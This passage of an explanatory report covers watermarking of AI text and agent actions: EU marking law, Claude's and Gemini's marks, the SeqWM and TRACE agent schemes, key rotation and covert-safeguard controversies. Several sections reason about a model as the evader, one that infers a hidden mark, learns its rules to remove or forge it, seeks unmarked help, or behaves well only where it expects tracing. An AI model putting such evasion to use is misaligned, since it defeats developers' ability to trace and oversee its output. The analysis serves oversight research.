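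Absorbing a mark could even make it harder for the model to detect, because the model would lose its unmarked reference. If the student has learned to give "overcast" a probability of 64%, the teacher's marked text matches its predictions, and the evidence of 0.12 nats per occurrence disappears. But if software with the same key also marks the student's own output, it raises the probability again, from 64% to 87% in the one-round example, so the student's predictions still differ from the software's picks.

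### Marked text in real training data

Watermarked text from Gemini and the 19 Claude models on Anthropic's current list now reaches the web, so future training sets will contain some of it. How much existing sets contain is unknown. There seems to be no published count for any real web collection, and the 2026 measurements all come from training sets that researchers built themselves.

The smallest shares in those experiments are still fairly large. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, made randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often in a dataset, then looked for the same pairs in the replies of models trained on it. They detected the mark with a p-value below 0.01 when less than 5% of the training tokens were marked. This type of mark differs from the ones on Gemini and Claude, and is designed specifically to survive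 training.

All the text experiments also fine-tuned an existing model on a modest amount of new data. A model's initial training uses far more text from many sources, and the watermarked part comes from several developers with different keys. Text marked with any one key is probably far less than 5% of the total, though there could be much more of it than in any of these experiments. Nobody seems to have tested whether the share or the amount matters more at that scale.

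Deliberate copying would put a much higher share of watermarked text in the training data. *Watermark Basins* notes that AI developers and security researchers have reported outsiders collecting reasoning text from commercial models in bulk to train competitors. A developer that trains a new model on an older model's answers would also be using text from a single source, possibly all watermarked with one key. Google and Anthropic could look for their own marks in their newer models, since they have the keys, the weights and the training data, but neither appears to have published such a test.

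## What would oversight lose if hidden marks could be inferred?

The watermarks now in commercial use would lose little if a model discovered that they exist, because their developers have announced them. They would lose more if the model learned which words the key favours. A mark that works only while nobody suspects it could lose much of its value if a model began to suspect it. How much a developer should worry therefore depends on the mark's purpose, which in much recent marking is to comply with European law.

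### The European duty to mark output

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to make sure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. It has also covered older systems since 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Content in circulation before August can stay unmarked, according to another law firm, Cobalt. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL.

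The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code written by independent experts. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the law, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

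For most content, the code requires both digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short texts are exempt, but anything longer than 200 tokens must be marked. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks may be less reliable at that length. In the earlier example with a green share of 60%, a 200-token passage scored 2.8, well below the usual threshold of 4.

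Signatories must also provide a free detector for anyone who might come across the content. For plain text, they may restrict access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, but only until more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. One option is a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which company's detector to use. Anyone who could read the signpost, including a model with the right software, could confirm without any statistical analysis that a text is marked.

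### Claude, Gemini and a shared text method

Anthropic introduced Claude's watermark to comply with this law. Every Claude model launched since 2 August has had it from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older models. Anthropic says it applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. The mark is also present in supported models used through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, users see no label and can't turn the mark off, and Anthropic first disclosed the change in a help-centre update.

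The mark shows only that Claude probably had some part in the text, and contains no information about the user, their organisation or the conversation. Claude's part may have been small. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry the mark after Claude has translated or tidied it.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. The company offers access to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

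Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced that year that Google DeepMind had released the SynthID-Text method for any developer to use. Because the method is public, keeping the mark hidden depends mainly on keeping the key secret.

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI has focused on marking images and audio rather than text. Anthropic and Google share a text method, so a flaw in it could affect both companies, even though they use different keys.

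### Marking what agents do

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending a message. If something goes wrong, investigators may need to know which agent was responsible. A text watermark is little help, because the agent uses several tokens to choose a tool, and the watermark mostly affects how those tokens are worded, not which tool it chooses. The tokens are also usually missing from the record. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed only the final actions.

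Their own scheme, SeqWM, marks the choice of action. At each step, the software obtains the agent's probability P(b) for every available action b. It then uses the key and the last few actions to select m random subsets of the available actions. If s(b) is the number of subsets that contain b, the marked probability is

P_marked(b) = P(b)·e^(γ·s(b)/m) / Z

where γ sets the strength of the mark and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With one subset and γ = 2, this is the green-list boost of δ = 2 applied to actions.

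An and colleagues report that the mark does not raise the overall frequency of any action, only how strongly each action depends on the ones before it. An observer who simply counts actions would therefore find nothing. But the same recent actions always favour the same next ones, so the mark has the weakness of a text watermark under a fixed key. When γ is small and the agent has no preference among its options, the KL divergence per step is approximately

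D ≈ γ²·p₀(1−p₀) / (2m)

where p₀ is the share of actions in each subset. With γ = 0.5, one subset and p₀ = ½, this is about 0.03 nats. Even an observer who knew which actions to count would need about 150 steps to collect 4.6 nats, and an observer without the key would need many more.

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that resells another developer's agent under its own name. The reseller keeps the logs, so it can delete or rewrite entries before anyone checks them. TRACE protects against this with two marks that have separate keys. One affects which action the agent takes, using the same selection rule as Aaronson's text scheme and a key combined with the preceding content. The other sometimes adds a redundant log entry, which changes the number of entries for a decision. Deleting entries leaves most of the mark on the actions intact, and rewriting them does not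 change the number of entries. A reseller that does both can defeat the scheme, but only by damaging the logs it sells.

In tests on two sets of agent tasks, ToolBench and ALFWorld, agents marked with TRACE succeeded as often as unmarked ones. A scheme that favoured certain actions, as a green list favours words, lowered the success rate by up to 8.1 percentage points. The mark on actions was still detectable after 70% of steps were deleted.

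Agents make few choices that can carry a mark. Gao and colleagues counted about 1.4 per task on ToolBench and 23 to 25 on ALFWorld. A decision with only one possible action carries no signal, so the key holder has to combine evidence from several short tasks. An observer without the key would need far more tasks.

TRACE's mark on actions is distortion-free, but repetition could still expose it if the key is fixed. Anyone who reads the log can presumably see the redundant entries, and the key hides only which decisions get them.

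An and colleagues mainly study logs with missing steps, and Gao and colleagues study a dishonest reseller. Neither paper treats the agent as the adversary. An agent might have an advantage over outside observers because it gives the software its probabilities before the software chooses. If the agent keeps a record of those probabilities, it has an unmarked reference that outside observers lack. It would still have only a few dozen decisions to compare with that reference.

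### What has to stay secret

Some marks depend only on the secrecy of the key, some also on limited access to the detector, and some on nobody knowing that the mark exists. Google's image watermark is now in the first group, since anyone can use its detector. Claude's text watermark is in the second. ActHook, an earlier agent scheme described by Gao and colleagues, is in the third. It plants unusual actions in a dataset of agent logs, and these reappear in any model trained on a stolen copy. The mark works best if the thief doesn't know to look for it.

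| What must stay secret | If a model suspects the mark | If it confirms the mark | If it learns the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the key | Nothing is lost | Nothing is lost | Removal and forging become easier |
| The key and the detector | Nothing is lost | Little is lost | Removal and forging become easier, but the model can't check its results |
| The key, the detector and the mark's existence | The model may behave differently wherever it expects a mark | The mark no longer catches the model off guard | The mark may also produce false evidence |

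If a developer has announced its watermark, a model that confirms the mark is there learns only what is already public. Learning the watermark's rules is more serious, because the model might then be able to remove or forge the mark. Removal would make the detector's negative results less reliable, and forgery would do the same to its positive results. The mark would still be readable in text that nobody had tried to alter, which is most of what the EU rules are meant to cover.

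Restricting access to a detector matters because the detector can show directly whether a single text is watermarked. Without access, an observer may need thousands of responses to confirm a watermark and cannot reliably tell whether an attempt to remove it has worked. The code of practice allows this restriction because unreliable results could mislead the public, but it also directs signatories to protect their detectors where open access could weaken the watermark.

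A model that merely suspects a covert mark in its text can change what the developer learns. It can't stop the sampling software from adding the mark, so the text remains traceable. But it can behave well wherever it thinks someone could trace the text, so the developer no longer sees what it would do unobserved. A mistaken suspicion has the same effect. This may already be happening to some extent, since recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

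Older evidence remains usable in all these cases except forging. If a model learns the rules today, the text it produced last month is still marked, and the developer can still test it. But a forger could pass off new text as old unless there is a reliable record of when the text appeared.

### Users and models as evaders

Nearly all the evidence on evasion comes from people trying to remove a mark from a model's output. A student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay can rewrite it by hand or with another company's model. The watermarked model has no control over either step. There seems to be no published case of a model trying to remove its own text watermark.

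Removing the mark would be harder for a model than for a student in one respect, because the model's rewrites also carry the mark. It would need help from an unmarked model or a person. If the model works on its developer's servers, the developer can record those requests for help, but it can't see a student's editing.

Evasion by a model would also have different consequences from evasion by students. If a tenth of students remove the mark, the detector still works on the rest of the essays. But all copies of a model have the same weights, so if one copy can evade the mark, the others probably can too. The mark could then stop working for every copy at once, and in the cases where it matters most, when the model is trying to hide something. However, testing a single copy before release could reveal the problem.

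The code requires signatories to test their marks against copying, removal, regeneration and modification. That wording could cover a model that tries to remove its own mark, but all four happen to content after a system has produced it. A company could pass such tests without examining whether its model can recognise the mark.

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, a log of its outputs could do much of what a hidden mark does. The developer could compare a suspicious text with the log, and knowing about the log would not help the model erase it. The code allows companies to log outputs in addition to marking them, but not instead, and limits how long they keep the data and who can see it. Logs are no use for copies of the model that run elsewhere. They are also less reliable when another company keeps them, which is why Gao and colleagues put the mark in the agent's behaviour.

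### What the defences cost

An undetectable scheme would stop a model from confirming the mark or learning its rules from its outputs, provided the mathematical assumptions hold. Current designs either produce a mark that small edits can destroy or need more entropy than ordinary text has. No developer appears to have deployed such a scheme for text.

Restricting access to the detector takes few resources, but it excludes most of the people the mark is supposed to help. Someone who receives a suspicious letter has to ask a journalist or researcher with access to check it. The restriction may also be hard to enforce. The code encourages query limits as a defence against attackers, but it also provides for unlimited free use by media, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations, any of which could leak access.

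Using several signals protects against the failure of any one. Metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot or converts a file, while a watermark in the image may survive. If the signals have independent keys, learning the rules of one reveals nothing about the others. But the developer has to decide what counts as a detection, because accepting either of two signals adds up the false alarms of both, while requiring both lets an evader escape by removing one. Plain text has fewer signals to combine because it can't carry metadata. Bontcheva and colleagues also judged that forensic detectors, which look for signs of machine origin without a deliberate mark, were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

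Changing keys makes it harder to collect enough text to learn the rules of any one key. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 marked texts to learn the rules of a single key. If a developer spread its output evenly over 1,000 unrelated keys, an observer who could not tell which key marked which text would need about 10 million texts to get 10,000 for each key. The pattern would also be much harder for a model to learn from training on the output.

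The cost is a higher rate of false alarms, because the detector has to try every key. If each key has a false alarm rate α, the chance that at least one of K keys gives a false alarm is at most

K·α

If a detector tests a text against 1,000 keys, each with a false positive rate of one in a million, the chance that at least one key wrongly flags the text is at most one in a thousand. Suppose a university checks 20,000 essays that students wrote without any AI. It should expect one false accusation in every 50 such batches with a single key, but up to 20 in each batch with 1,000 keys.

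The developer can bring the overall false alarm rate back to one in a million by allowing each key a rate of only one in a billion. The detection threshold then rises from about 4.75 standard deviations to 6. If 60% of a text's tokens are green, compared with the 50% expected by chance, the detector would need about 900 tokens instead of 565. This increase is moderate given that the observer must collect a thousand times as much text, but it makes short texts, already the hardest to detect, even harder. Checking each text also takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

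Old keys accumulate as well. Under the code, a replacement detector must still recognise content that the developer marked earlier, so the developer can't retire its old keys. A developer that changed its key every day would have 1,000 keys in less than three years. Knowing when a text was written would reduce the number of keys to try, but copied text often has no reliable date.

Gesny and Giboulot argue that changing keys may not work at all for some purposes. In the scenario described earlier, each user's images carry a hidden message that identifies the user. A service that had used many keys would not know which one to trust when reading that message. Giving each user a separate key would not help, because the service would need to know who the user was to choose the right key, and if it knew that, it would not need the watermark.

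This objection applies to marks that identify someone. Claude's watermark gives only evidence for or against Claude's involvement, so Anthropic could check a text against many keys and accept the extra false alarms. But a developer that wanted a mark to show which customer, agent or copy of a model had produced a text would face the problem Gesny and Giboulot describe. Changing keys is therefore hardest for the marks that would be most informative to an investigator.

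### Covert measures and public trust

The argument for keeping watermarks secret is that people and models can prepare for a check they know about. A hidden mark could reveal that a model had sent text somewhere it shouldn't, or that a competitor had trained on stolen data, before anyone thought to remove the evidence. But disclosure lets outsiders test whether a measure works, object to it and judge whether its use is fair.

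Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026 over a safeguard that was not a watermark. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, included a measure against people using it to develop competing frontier models. When the system detected such a request, it would make Claude's help less effective without telling the user. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original document, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The measure would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

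Researchers and developers objected within hours. Many accepted that a company could refuse a request, but not that it could secretly give a worse answer. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopoly.

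Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records on 11 June that the safeguard now hands such requests to an Opus model, and that users see a notice when this happens. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company explained why it had first hidden the safeguard: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". A hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests and cause few false alarms. The company concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should know which safeguards are in place and why. It also warned that making the safeguard visible might mean more false alarms while it improved the new version.

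The comparison with watermarks is imperfect. The safeguard gave users worse answers, whereas a watermark should leave quality unchanged. Anthropic had also disclosed the safeguard from the start, though deep in a 319-page document, and hid only whether it was affecting a particular answer. A secret text watermark would probably cause less anger, but people might still object if they learned a company could trace their text without their knowledge.

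Disclosure has already helped reveal a possible fault in Claude's watermark. Anthropic had published a list of marked models. Desyatirikov compared it with the models' behaviour and found no sign of the mark on one of them, Haiku 4.5. Nobody outside the company could have made that comparison if the mark had been secret. A developer could try to get the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by adding a covert mark alongside the announced one. No company is known to have done this with text, but outsiders would be unlikely to know if one had.
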